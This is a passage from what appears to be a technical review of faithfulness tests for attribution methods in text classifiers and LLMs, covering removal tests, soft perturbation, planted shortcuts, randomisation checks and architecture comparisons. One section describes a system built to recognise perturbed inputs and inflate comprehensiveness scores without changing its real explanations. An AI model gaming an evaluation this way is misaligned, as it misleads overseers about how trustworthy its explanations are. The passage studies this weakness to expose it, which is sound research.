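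Such reversals are rare in these results. Changing the operator moved the win rate across 50% in only three of the 28 combinations, and by less than a point in one of those. On the three datasets with short texts, deletion gave a higher win rate than infill by a median of 1.7 points. On IMDB's long reviews, infill gave the higher rate for four of the seven models. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that deleting most of a long review damages it severely, while infill preserves its length.

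Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both operators and treating disagreement between them as uncertainty about the explanation. This is sensible because the operators can fail for different reasons. Infill can insert competing evidence, such as a phrase about football in a report on a merger. Their list of filtered words didn't include topic words for AG News, so some replacements could point directly to another label. In a check of 490 texts, 3.7% contained leftover label words, and the win rate on those differed by 3 points, which was not statistically significant.

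A third operator, masking, failed with GPT-2. On 100 sentences from SST-2, attention had a win rate of 59.8% with deletion and about 13% with either of two kinds of mask. Basu and Chakraborty attribute the drop to degenerate outputs. Their formula counts a tie as a loss, so if the model gives nearly the same output for any heavily masked text, even a good attribution will rarely win.

### Explanations that do worse than chance

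With deletion, the win rate against random sets of words was below 50% in 18 of the 56 combinations of model, dataset and method. Of these, 14 used gradients. In some sentences, the gradient method ranked the opening word "a" highest and left out adjectives such as "tender" and "heartfelt", and the words it selected lost to every random set.

The count of 18 overstates how certain the problem is. Nine of the rates lie between 45% and 50%, and the confidence intervals that Basu and Chakraborty report for other results extend 2 to 6 points on either side. Only two of the 56 rates are below 40%, the threshold they use in their chart: gradients for GPT-2 on e-SNLI (29.5%) and for DeepSeek on AG News (39.1%).

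The retention formula may also produce some of these results. As written, it reverses the ranking whenever the model scores the predicted label higher on an empty text than on the full one, because the denominator is then negative. For example, if the full text scores 0.70 and the empty text 0.80, the set of words that lowers the score most gets the highest retention. Basu and Chakraborty don't report how often this happened.

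For BERT, they report the share of individual texts on which the highlighted words were significantly better than random. This was 57.4% for gradients and 33.2% for attention on IMDB, and 11.4% for LIME on SST-2. Every other result for these two datasets, and all the results for e-SNLI, BoolQ and MultiRC, were 0%. These zeros are weaker evidence against the methods than they seem. With 100 random sets per text, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101. If the correction for multiple tests covers 500 texts, none can count as significant unless at least 50 do, so the reported share must be either 0 or at least 10%.

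Basu and Chakraborty also compared the win rates with human rationales on e-SNLI. For GPT-2, DeepSeek and Mistral, the correlation between a text's win rate and its overlap with the annotators' marks was between −0.02 and 0.03. This supports the view that overlap can't replace a test of faithfulness. However, GPT-2 classified only 31% to 34% of e-SNLI examples correctly in their experiments with prompts, which is about chance for three labels. We have little reason to expect a model that is guessing to use the words that people mark as evidence for the correct label. A win rate based on 50 random sets is also noisy for a single text, which weakens any correlation.

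### A base model with the highest score

Llama 3.1 8B, which had only been pretrained, had the highest win rate in the main experiments. On e-SNLI, its gradient attributions won 97.2% of comparisons under deletion and 90.1% under infill. On SST-2, the same model was near chance, with win rates of 53.2% for attention and 46.0% for gradients. Attributions can therefore score very well on a model that has only been pretrained, but the result for one task doesn't predict the result for another.

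Basu and Chakraborty conclude that instruction-tuned models have more faithful attributions on sentiment tasks, and that their additional training is probably the reason. Their data can't support this, because they didn't test base and instruction-tuned versions of the same model. Attention also had the same win rate on SST-2, 53.2%, for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 and the base Llama 3.1.

Other settings changed the results at least as much as the choice of model did. With GPT-2 on e-SNLI, the win rate of gradients ranged from 14.7% to 68.6% across three prompt wordings. On German reviews, increasing the highlighted share from 10% to 50% of tokens raised GPT-2's win rate for attention from 47.2% to 66.6%. The choice of unit also mattered in a small trial of a DeepSeek reasoning model on 50 arithmetic problems, where the score for how necessary the top units were to the answer was 0.13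 for tokens and 0.80 for whole reasoning steps.

Results in six other languages also varied widely. With deletion, attention won 82.7% of comparisons for Qwen in German, but 39.1% for Llama 3.1. The most extreme result, 15.8% for GPT-2 in French, is doubtful because a second table gives 49.0%, without explanation, for what appears to be the same setting.

These win rates measure only how well the highlighted words preserve the prediction when other words are removed, so they correspond to sufficiency, not comprehensiveness. The comparison with random sets also doesn't remove all the effects of unnatural text. A method that highlights whole phrases may win partly because the text it leaves is closer to a sentence than scattered random words are. The test also takes about 50 times as many queries as a single score, and Basu and Chakraborty haven't yet shown that it is practical for models with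 70 billion parameters or more.

### Soft perturbation and the number of words kept

Soft perturbation is meant to reduce the damage by avoiding a sharp cut-off. Zhao and Shan used it to test ReAGent, and Ghasemi Madani and colleagues used it to test Noiser. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) describes a version that keeps each token's embedding with a probability equal to the token's attribution score, and otherwise sets the embedding to zero. A token with a score of 0.8 is kept in 80% of the random draws.

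The test then measures how far the model's distribution over next tokens has moved, using the Hellinger distance:

H(P, Q) = (1/√2) × √[ Σ_i (√p_i − √q_i)² ]

This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Let H₀ be the distance when every embedding is zero, H_keep the distance when tokens survive in proportion to their scores, and H_remove the distance when they disappear in proportion to their scores. Then

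Soft-NS = max(0, H₀ − H_keep) / H₀

Soft-NC = H_remove / H₀

Soft-NS is the soft version of sufficiency and Soft-NC that of comprehensiveness. High is good for both.

The weakness is that the scores determine how many words are kept as well as which ones. A method that gives every word a score of 1 doesn't distinguish between words, yet it gets a perfect result on both tests. Soft-NS keeps the whole text, so H_keep is 0 and the result is 1. Soft-NC removes the whole text, so H_remove equals H₀ and the result is again 1.

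Huang and Chan found the same effect in practice with Llama 3.1 8B on IMDB reviews:

| Method | Average words kept | Soft-NS |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |

Value zeroing measures the effect of setting a token's internal representation to zero. Random scoring beat value zeroing and the other established methods in this experiment, apparently because it kept more of the review. The published rankings of ReAGent and Noiser may therefore depend partly on the average size of each method's scores.

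Huang and Chan's correction raises all the scores for a text to a power α, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share π of the words:

(1/m) Σ_i s_i^α = π

where m is the number of tokens. With α = ½, for example, scores of 0.64, 0.25 and 0.01 become 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1. The ranking is unchanged, but the expected number of words kept rises from 0.9 to 1.4. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and use the area under the resulting curve.

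Random scores now came last, as they should, on the corrected Soft-NS in all ten combinations of two models (a Llama and a Mistral) and five datasets. The corrected Soft-NC still can't reliably distinguish an attribution from noise, because random scores came first for one model and second for the other on SST-2.

Huang and Chan's own attribution method, Grad-ELLM, has the best average on the corrected Soft-NC for both models. For one model, it falls behind value zeroing, attention and DeepLIFT if BoolQ is excluded. Scores on BoolQ reach 2.4 because Soft-NC is not capped at 1. For the other model, Grad-ELLM leads DeepLIFT by only 0.520 to 0.517. Equalising the number of words removes one source of unfairness, but zeroed embeddings are still unlike any text the models were trained on.

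### Raising the score without changing the explanation

Hsia and colleagues showed that a model can get a much better comprehensiveness score while its predictions and explanations on ordinary texts stay effectively the same. Their method works because a text with parts removed is easy to recognise.

They put a second BERT model, the detector, in front of a classifier. For each training text, they gave the detector the original, the highlighted words alone and the text without those words, and trained it to recognise which of these it had received and which label the highlighted words supported. With two labels, that makes five cases. The combined system then follows three rules:

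1. If the text is an original, return the classifier's normal output.
2. If it contains only the highlighted words for a label, return that label with a probability of 1.
3. If it is a text without those words, give that label a probability of 0.

A user would notice no difference on ordinary texts. In a removal test, the system shows full confidence in its prediction with the highlighted words and none without them. The table shows results before and after adding the detector, with the top 10% of tokens highlighted. Higher is better for both measures because Hsia and colleagues reverse the sign of sufficiency.

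| Method | Film reviews, comprehensiveness | Film reviews, sufficiency | BoolQ, comprehensiveness | BoolQ, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 → 0.89 | −0.11 → −0.09 | 0.05 → 0.59 | −0.01 → 0.16 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 → 0.83 | −0.08 → −0.09 | 0.03 → 0.73 | 0.00 → 0.25 |
| LIME | 0.38 → 0.82 | −0.01 → 0.00 | 0.09 → 0.73 | 0.08 → 0.26 |
| Random | 0.01 → 0.65 | −0.06 → 0.12 | 0.01 → 0.65 | −0.06 → 0.12 |

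The F1 score for the predictions stayed at 92.4 on film reviews and 58.4 on BoolQ. With the detector, even random highlights scored higher on comprehensiveness than any real method did without it.

The random results in the table are identical for the two datasets, which is very unlikely for separate experiments and suggests a copying error. Hsia and colleagues include these rows in their average gains. Without them, the average gain in comprehensiveness is still 0.57 on film reviews and 0.63 on BoolQ, so the main finding stands. But the gain in sufficiency on film reviews nearly vanishes, because none of the three real methods changed by more than 0.02. Hsia and colleagues also state that the detector raised confidence in the highlighted words to 100% on film reviews, which doesn't fit the negative sufficiency of attention and integrated gradients.

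The claim that explanations stay the same is most secure for attention, because computing attention requires only the original text. LIME runs the model on texts with missing words, so its explanation stays the same only if the detector classifies those texts as originals.

Few developers would deliberately build such a system, but a model could acquire similar behaviour by accident if its developers trained it to score well on these measures. Two systems with the same predictions and highlights scored 0.18 and 0.89 on comprehensiveness, so a higher score for one model doesn't establish that its explanations are more faithful. Comparing the highlights with random words wouldn't necessarily reveal the manipulation, because the detector learns to recognise the highlighted words in particular.

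Low scores can be uninformative as well. Kamp and colleagues trained BERT and ModernBERT on sequences of 20 punctuation marks with random labels, so there was nothing to learn. The plain gradient still scored certain positions or marks much higher than others, depending on the model. Its comprehensiveness and sufficiency were both about 0, much like those of five other methods, because the models' predictions hardly changed whichever marks were removed.

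## Tests in which the right answer is known in advance

A removal test measures how a prediction changes, but the tester doesn't know which words the model used. To know those words in advance, the tester can build the data or the model accordingly, and then check whether an attribution method identifies them.

### Planting a shortcut

A shortcut is a rule that a model picks up from its training data but that won't hold elsewhere, such as the film ratings that let BERT ignore a review's prose. Bastings and colleagues planted shortcuts made of new tokens that occur nowhere in the original data. They copied real texts, inserted the tokens at random positions and set the label by one of three rules:

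- Single token: "#0" means label 0 and "#1" means label 1.
- Token in context: "#0" or "#1" determines the label only if another special token is also present.
- Ordered pair: the text contains both "#0" and "#1", and whichever comes first determines the label.

The planted texts made each dataset 20% larger. For the two-token rules, Bastings and colleagues also inserted one of the special tokens into some of the original texts without changing the label, so a single special token did not predict the label.

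Models trained on the mixed data labelled at least 99.7% of new planted texts correctly, so they had learnt the rule. Models trained only on the original data got 50% of the same texts right, so the texts contained no other clues to the label. On average, accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 percentage points.

Precision is the share of the rule's k tokens that are among the k highest-scored tokens. The table gives precision on the short sentences of SST-2 and the long reviews of IMDB. For integrated gradients, the baseline was the unknown-word token for the LSTM and the mask token for BERT.

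| Model | Method | SST-2, single | SST-2, context | SST-2, pair | IMDB, single | IMDB, context | IMDB, pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | gradient norm | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| LSTM | input times gradient | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| LSTM | integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| LSTM | LIME | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
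| BERT | gradient norm | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| BERT | input times gradient | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| BERT | integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| BERT | LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

The gradient norm was clearly the best method for BERT, but on the LSTM it typically found only one of the two tokens. Input times gradient found every one-token shortcut in the LSTM, but its score dropped to 0.35 when the rule needed a second token in a long review. Testing the LSTM with only one-token shortcuts would have made three of the four methods look perfect. Each figure comes from one training run, so small gaps mean little, but a gap between 0.99 and 0.50 is unlikely to be chance.

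How the gradient vector was reduced to one score mattered as much as the choice of method. When Bastings and colleagues averaged the coordinates instead of taking the norm, the gradient's precision on BERT fell to between 0.34 and 0.46. Atanasova and colleagues had found almost no difference between averaging and the norm in their combined score for the plain gradient, so a developer who relied on that score could have chosen averaging and missed most planted tokens.

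### Randomising the weights

An attribution can't be explaining what a model learnt if it stays the same after that learning is destroyed. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this idea in two tests on image classifiers. First, they replaced the weights with random values, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the attributions with the original ones. Second, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new model until it had memorised over 95% of them.

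Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values during the backward pass, produced nearly the same maps even when all the weights were random. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use a model. The plain gradient's maps changed, so it passed. Integrated gradients and input times gradient had mixed results. Their maps still looked like the input image, and the absolute values of their scores stayed correlated with the original ones, but the correlation of the signed scores fell to zero almost immediately.

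Passing this test is weak evidence for a method, because a method that returns random numbers also passes. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, proved that noise scores close to the best possible on a common similarity measure. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* therefore calls the checks necessary but not sufficient.

A good method can also do badly on the weight randomisation test. Randomising the top layers leaves the lower ones intact, and if the lower layers ignore a feature, no layer above them can use it. A faithful attribution should then give that feature a low score both before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues found that guided backpropagation and LRP did worse than gradient methods on weight randomisation, but better on a test that blurred parts of the image and measured the effect on the prediction.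 They concluded that weight randomisation can't be used to rank methods. The result also depends on the task. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), guided backpropagation passed when each image contained several objects and only one of them determined the label.

The results for images don't transfer directly to text. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) point out that multiplying a gradient by the pixels reproduces the outline of the picture whatever the weights are. An embedding has no outline, and its positive and negative coordinates tend to cancel when added up. In their BERT classifier for SST-2, the median similarity between integrated gradients before and after randomisation was close to zero. Their averages cover only ten sentences.

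Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, seem to have found the opposite. They took the top quarter of tokens from a trained classifier and compared it with the top quarter from two other models. One was a classifier trained from a different random start, and the other was a copy with random output layers. The table gives the overlap as intersection over union, in percent, averaged over four encoder models and four datasets:

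| Method | Two trained models | Trained model and randomised copy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 68 | 69 |
| SmoothGrad | 67 | 64 |
| Integrated gradients | 56 | 50 |
| KernelSHAP | 65 | 29 |

Two random selections would overlap by about 14%, so the randomisation appears to have had little effect on the gradient methods. But Zafar and colleagues randomised only the layers above the encoder, which kept everything it had learnt, so Binder and colleagues' objection applies. They also reduced the gradient vectors to norms. A random output layer can turn evidence for one label into evidence against it, and a norm can't show that change. Kokhlikyan and colleagues kept the signs, which may explain much of the disagreement. KernelSHAP's scores are also signed, so its lower overlap doesn't necessarily mean that it is more faithful.

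Zafar and colleagues also ran a removal test on the randomised copies. Every method beat random scores, and they counted this as a failure. That judgement is hard to accept, because a model with a random output layer still computes something from the text, and a faithful method should find the words that affect the model's output. The result is a better argument against using removal scores as evidence of what a model learnt in training.

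The choice between tokens and sentences as units can affect the result of this test through chance alone. *More Than Words* (2021) found that attributions to sentences usually distinguished trained from untrained models better than attributions to tokens. With SHAP on BERT, the trained and untrained models' top quarters of sentences had no overlap for 49% of IMDB reviews. But the top quarter of an eight-sentence review is two sentences, and two randomly chosen pairs would share no sentence 54% of the time.

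The way the input is altered also matters. *Double Trouble* (2021) compared deleting a word with replacing it by a language model's suggestions. When the classifier's last layer was randomised, the size of the scores changed about 1.5 times less with replacement than with deletion. One reason is that replacement gives low scores to easily predicted words, such as "hot" before "air balloons", a weakness that ReAGent shares.

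### Hiding one sentence in a long text

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, adapted the needle-in-a-haystack test, which developers use to check whether a model can find a fact in a long prompt. They hid a made-up sentence, "The password to get into the zone of Hagazin is 'Yin'", in unrelated prose and asked the model for the password. Once they had confirmed that the answer was right, they computed attributions for it and measured

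Hit Ratio = scores on the system prompt, the hidden sentence and the question / all scores

They tested seven existing methods and a new one of their own, Attention Bias Optimization (ABO). These are some of the Hit Ratios for Mistral 7B, in percent, by the length of the prompt in tokens:

| Method | 1,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores for all tokens | 7.2 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
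| Gradient norm | 10.2 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| AT2 | 20.4 | 14.4 | 10.0 | 5.6 |
| ABO | 45.3 | 27.8 | 18.9 | 15.4 |

AT2 was the best existing method in this test at every prompt length, but it gave about 80% of its total score to irrelevant text in the shortest prompts and 94% in the longest. Much of the misplaced score went to punctuation and common words such as "the" and "of".

Zhang and colleagues describe this as a collapse in accuracy, but the first row of the table falls just as steeply. The prompts contain about 72 relevant tokens at every length, while the number of irrelevant tokens grows from 928 to 9,928. AT2 gave the average relevant token 3.3 times the score of the average irrelevant token in the shortest prompts and 8.2 times in the longest. By this measure, AT2 distinguished them better in the longest prompts, and its Hit Ratio fell because there were so many more irrelevant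 tokens. The gradient norm distinguished them poorly in both, with ratios of 1.5 and 1.6.

A low Hit Ratio therefore suggests that sums of scores over a passage may be unreliable, but it doesn't show that the highest-scored tokens are wrong. *TokenShapley* (2025) tested whether methods could identify the right entry in a list of keys and values about 5,000 tokens long. ContextCite was right in all 500 examples with 64 random samples per example, and still right in 81% to 83% with eight. The task is easy, since a simple text search would also get every example right.

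The Hit Ratio can also rise without any improvement in the ranking. Suppose ten relevant tokens score 4 each and 90 irrelevant ones score 1 each. The Hit Ratio is 40/130, or 31%. Squaring every score raises it to 160/250, or 64%, without changing the order of the tokens.

### Scoring tokens by adjusting attention

Zhang and colleagues got the idea for ABO from prompts that gave three contradictory passwords, "Yin", "Vin" and "Kin". The models consistently preferred the first. When Zhang and colleagues increased the attention to the second sentence, the probability of "Vin" rose from about 14% to 40%, overtaking "Yin".

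ABO adds a number α_j to the attention that every head in every layer gives to token j, before the softmax. It then searches for the values that minimise

−log p(y | x, α) + λ Σ_j σ(α_j)

where y is the answer, x is the prompt, σ squeezes each value into the range from 0 to 1, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The first term favours more attention to tokens that make the answer likelier, and the second favours less attention to everything else. The resulting values of α are the attributions.

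ABO had the highest Hit Ratio on all three models at every length, though it never reached 50%. Part of its lead may come from the penalty, which concentrates the scores on a few tokens, much as squaring does. A second test avoids this problem because it uses only the ranking of the tokens. Zhang and colleagues removed the lowest-scored tokens from long question-answering prompts. With 95% of the tokens removed, Qwen3-14B answered 51.2% of the questions correctly using ABO's ranking and 36.2% using AT2's. With half removed, the two accuracies were almost equal (81.7% and 81.2%).

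It's less clear that ABO measures what the model relied on. It finds tokens that would make the answer more likely if the model attended to them more, and these may be tokens that the model overlooked. In one arithmetic problem, a DeepSeek model overlooked the word "remaining" and got the wrong answer, and extra attention to that word corrected it. Increasing attention to words chosen by hand fixed 45 of 50 such errors. If a developer ran ABO with the correct answer as the target, "remaining" would probably score highly because the model had overlooked it. ABO also needs a separate optimisation for every prompt, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that its results vary between runs.

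The experiment with three passwords also shows that the answer a test's designer expects can be wrong. A designer could reasonably call all three sentences relevant, but the models mostly used the first, so an attribution that divided the credit equally would be wrong. A model may also ignore a hidden sentence if it already knows the fact, which is why invented names such as "Hagazin" are useful. Zhang and colleagues assume that the surrounding prose has no influence on the answer, but it could change the answer's probability even when the model answers correctly. Running the model without the hidden sentence would check whether the model uses it, and running it without the surrounding prose would check whether the prose has any influence.

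### Training on data with nothing to learn

Kamp and colleagues instead removed every clue to the label. Besides the punctuation data, they built sequences of 20 tokens from "table", "the" and full stops, and others from full stops and commas alone, all with random labels. They trained BERT and its 2024 successor ModernBERT ten times on each dataset, and both models performed at about chance level. No position or token predicted the label, so the researchers expected each to get the highest attribution score equally often.

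The table gives the distance from that expectation, averaged over six attribution methods, where 0 means no preference and 1 is the maximum.

| Data | Position, BERT | Position, ModernBERT | Token, BERT | Token, ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "table", "the" and full stops | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Full stops and commas | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Different punctuation marks | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.29 |

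Attributions for BERT tended to favour particular positions, especially late ones, while those for ModernBERT tended to favour particular tokens. These preferences also depended on the attribution method. On ModernBERT with full stops and commas, the plain gradient had a position preference of 0.66, mostly for the first token, while integrated gradients had a position preference of 0.16 but favoured full stops over commas. Both methods explained the same models, so this difference can't come from the models alone.

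However, a steady preference may accurately reflect what the network computes. If the output of a network trained on random labels depends slightly on the first token, the gradient should highlight that token. Kamp and colleagues also counted only the highest-scored token in each text, however small its score. Since removing that token hardly changed the prediction, a slight bias among negligible scores could look like a strong preference. A developer can still use the test to learn which highlights to distrust when a model has little evidence for its prediction.

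In a second experiment, the models had to recognise causal language in real sentences. Kamp and colleagues joined three sentences that all contained causal language, or three that contained none, in all six possible orders. Each sentence appeared equally often in each position, so an unbiased method should not have favoured any position. Both models had F1 scores above 0.98. BERT's attributions still slightly favoured the last sentence, mainly in texts without causal language. For ModernBERT, the preference on those texts was only 0.01 to 0.03.

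BERT's attributions favoured the end of the input on texts with causal language, as they had on the artificial data, but the methods ranked differently by strength of preference. The strongest preferences on the causal texts came from integrated gradients for BERT and a version of SHAP for ModernBERT, rather than from the plain gradient. The sizes of the preferences aren't comparable between the experiments, because one used 20 token positions and the other used three sentence positions.

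### From planted cues to ordinary text

A planted token is an unusually easy target because it determines the label completely and nothing else in the text carries the same information. In an ordinary review, the evidence is spread over many words, none of them decisive. Leave-one-out would find "#1", the only clue to the label, but it misses redundant words such as "superb" and "moving". A method can therefore pass a test with planted tokens and still fail on the texts a developer cares about. Bastings and colleagues' results support this concern, since adding just one token to the rule changed which method did best on the LSTM.

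Failing such a test is more informative than passing it. If a method can't find the one token that decides a label, there is little reason to trust it to find weaker cues in the same model. This is a reason to distrust input times gradient on BERT, for example, but not on the LSTM.

Tests with planted cues are most informative about natural cues when the developer suspects a particular word or phrase, such as a rating or an actor's name. The developer can then plant a similar cue in their own data, train the same kind of model and choose the attribution method that finds the cue. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) presents a more specialised method, which scores words using only the attention heads it has identified as relevant to the shortcut. This may help detect shortcuts, but other heads can also contribute to a prediction, so the scores don't fully explain it.

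Adding several weak, overlapping cues would make the planted data more realistic. But a model could then reach high accuracy using only some of them, and the tester would no longer know which cues a faithful attribution should highlight.

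## Comparisons across architectures

Using planted tokens, Bastings and colleagues found that the best attribution method for BERT can miss half of what an LSTM relied on. A developer who is still choosing a model may also want to know whether attributions will be more faithful, stable or plausible for one kind of network than for another. Researchers usually answer this by running the same test on both networks and comparing the scores. A difference in scores may come from the architecture, the attribution method or the test.

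### What a fair comparison holds constant

To credit a difference to the architecture, researchers have to keep at least six other things the same:

| Held constant | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|
| Data | One model may get longer texts, or texts with more obvious evidence. |
| Attribution method | The method may suit one network's calculations and not the other's. |
| Target score | A logit can keep rising after the probability has levelled off. |
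| Operator | Deletion and replacement can put two models in opposite orders, as they did for Llama 3.2 and Qwen in Basu and Chakraborty's tests. |
| Accuracy | A model that is guessing may use no evidence that an attribution could find. |
| Size | A larger model may behave differently whatever its architecture. |

Using identical settings to test two models' attributions doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Suppose the attributions rank the words of a review identically for both models, but one model's logits are twice as large. Removing the top-ranked word lowers that model's logit by 4 and the other's by 2, so its attributions look more faithful even though the rankings are the same. Removing words may also disrupt one architecture more than another, regardless of which words are removed.

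Testing a random ranking of the words on each model helps with both problems. If removing the top-ranked words lowers the logit by 4 in one model and removing random words lowers it by 3, the attribution has added little. If the figures for the other model are 2 and 0.5, its attribution has added more, even though the logit fell less.

### Three architectures in 2020

Atanasova and colleagues met several of these conditions in their 2020 study. They trained a convolutional network (CNN), a bidirectional LSTM and BERT on e-SNLI, film reviews and tweets labelled by sentiment. Annotators had marked the evidence in all three datasets. For each combination, the researchers trained five copies from different random starts and applied the same nine attribution methods. These were leave-one-out, sampled Shapley values, LIME, and three gradient methods, each with the mean and with the norm. They measured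 five properties:

- agreement with the words that annotators marked
- faithfulness, measured by how fast the F1 score falls as a mask token replaces the highest-scored words
- how well the scores predict the model's confidence
- whether two copies of a model with similar internal activations for a text also get similar attributions for it
- whether two texts with similar activations in one model also get similar attributions

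The results were rescaled to between 0 and 1 and averaged. Gradient methods with the norm ranked first or second in all nine combinations of model and dataset. LIME ranked first in two of them, BERT on e-SNLI and the CNN on tweets. The table gives each classifier's F1 score and the best result any method achieved for it. The masking result is the area under the F1 curve, so lower is better.

| Dataset | Model | F1 | Average of five properties | Agreement with people | Masking |
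|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | BERT | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 37.1 |
| e-SNLI | CNN | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 31.6 |
| e-SNLI | LSTM | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.51 | 38.0 |
| Film reviews | BERT | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 49.1 |
| Film reviews | CNN | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.13 | 49.0 |
| Film reviews | LSTM | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.11 | 35.9 |
| Tweets | BERT | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 37.0 |
| Tweets | CNN | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 35.6 |
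| Tweets | LSTM | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 36.8 |

The CNN had the highest average across five properties on two datasets, and Atanasova and colleagues suggest that attribution methods may work less well on large, complex networks. But on the same two datasets, BERT's attributions agreed best with people. (Atanasova and colleagues write that agreement was always highest for BERT, but in their own figures it was higher for the CNN on tweets.) Which architecture is easier to explain therefore depends on the property, and can't be determined from an average of all five.

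A bad method can also have the best average. For the CNN on tweets, LIME had the best average of the nine methods, but its masking result was the worst, at 65.8, which made it less faithful by this test than random scores, at 56.5. For BERT on film reviews, the best average was 0.69, but no method did appreciably better on masking than random scores, which got 49.3. Random scores had an average of 0.52, higher than four of the nine methods.

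The film reviews also show why accuracy matters. The LSTM's masking result of 35.9 is far better than BERT's 49.1, largely because the LSTM was less accurate before any masking. Its F1 score starts at 0.57, and a classifier that gives every review the same label gets about 0.33, so the LSTM's area must lie roughly between 33 and 57, however good or bad the ranking. BERT's can reach 86. Even the LSTM's worst attribution method scored 46.0, better than BERT's best.

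Some of the agreement with people comes from the network's design and owes nothing to training. Atanasova and colleagues also computed attributions for copies with random weights. This is how well the gradient norm agreed with annotators:

| Model and dataset | Random scores | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, e-SNLI | 0.297 | 0.255 | 0.615 |
| LSTM, e-SNLI | 0.297 | 0.410 | 0.502 |
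| LSTM, film reviews | 0.079 | 0.106 | 0.108 |

On film reviews, the LSTM's attributions overlapped with human rationales more than random scores did, but nearly all of this advantage was present before training. This is probably because an LSTM's gradients depend on a word's position even without training, and annotators' marks aren't spread evenly over a text. Comparing two architectures by their overlap with human rationales is therefore unreliable unless the overlap is also measured for untrained copies of both.

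Two further differences limit what the study can establish about architecture. BERT was fully pretrained, while the CNN and the LSTM had only pretrained word vectors. The consistency measures also used activations from all of BERT's layers but only the final output of the LSTM, so they didn't measure quite the same thing in both models.

### Encoders, decoders and small edits

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, compared architectures by the stability of their explanations. Stability is easier to measure than faithfulness because it doesn't require knowing which words the model used. The researchers work at Workday, which sells software for personnel and finance departments, where an explanation that changes after someone corrects a typo is hard to defend to an auditor.

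They took 200 texts each from SST-2, AG News and IMDB and edited each text in 18 ways. The edits swapped or deleted characters, deleted or shuffled words, replaced words with synonyms, or translated the text into German and back. Most came in three strengths, affecting 5%, 10% or 20% of the text. With six models, this made 64,800 cases. They used leave-one-out to find the most important word before and after each edit, and counted how often it changed. The table shows averages over the three datasets.

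| Model | Parameters | Top word changed | Top word changed, label unchanged | Label unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 110 million | 47.5% | 47.1% | 99.2% |
| RoBERTa | 125 million | 46.5% | 46.5% | 100.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 14.7% | 12.5% | 96.1% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 15.0% | 13.3% | 96.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 billion | 11.9% | 10.5% | 96.8% |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 8.3% | 7.5% | 98.5% |

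The top word changed in 47% of cases for the two encoders and 12.5% for the four decoders. The gap remains when the label stays the same, so changed predictions don't explain it.

Model size might explain the difference between encoders and decoders. The smallest decoder has 56 times as many parameters as RoBERTa, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate size from architecture. From Llama 8B to Llama 70B, the rate fell from 15.0% to 8.3%. If the same trend held for smaller models, a decoder with 125 million parameters would have a rate of about 47%, close to that of the encoders. The same extrapolation from the two Qwen models gives about 50%. Extrapolating from two points is crude, but the data are compatible with architecture having no effect. Testing a small decoder such as GPT-2 would have been an easy way to check this.

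The models also classify differently. The decoders follow a prompt, and their label probabilities come from the next-token distribution, whereas the encoders have a separate classification layer. Zhang and colleagues don't state that they fine-tuned the encoders on these datasets, which matters because RoBERTa's label consistency was 1.000 on all three, even though some edits removed a fifth of the words. A classifier that gave every text the same label would get that result too, and its top word would be close to arbitrary because the label's probability would hardly depend on any word. The paper doesn't report accuracy figures, which would show whether this happened.

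The type of edit made an enormous difference:

| Edit | Encoders | Decoders |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting words | 83% | 20% |
| Shuffling words | 69% | 22% |
| Synonyms or back-translation | about 3% | about 2% |

Some changes after deletion are unavoidable, because the edits removed 12% of the words on average and a deleted word can't be the most important one. The counting method may have added others. As written, the formula compares the positions of the two top words, not the words themselves. If the software does the same, then deleting "A" from the start of a review moves "superb" from eighth place to seventh and counts as a change, even if "superb" is still the top word. That would also help explain the low rate of change for synonyms, which replace words without changing their positions.

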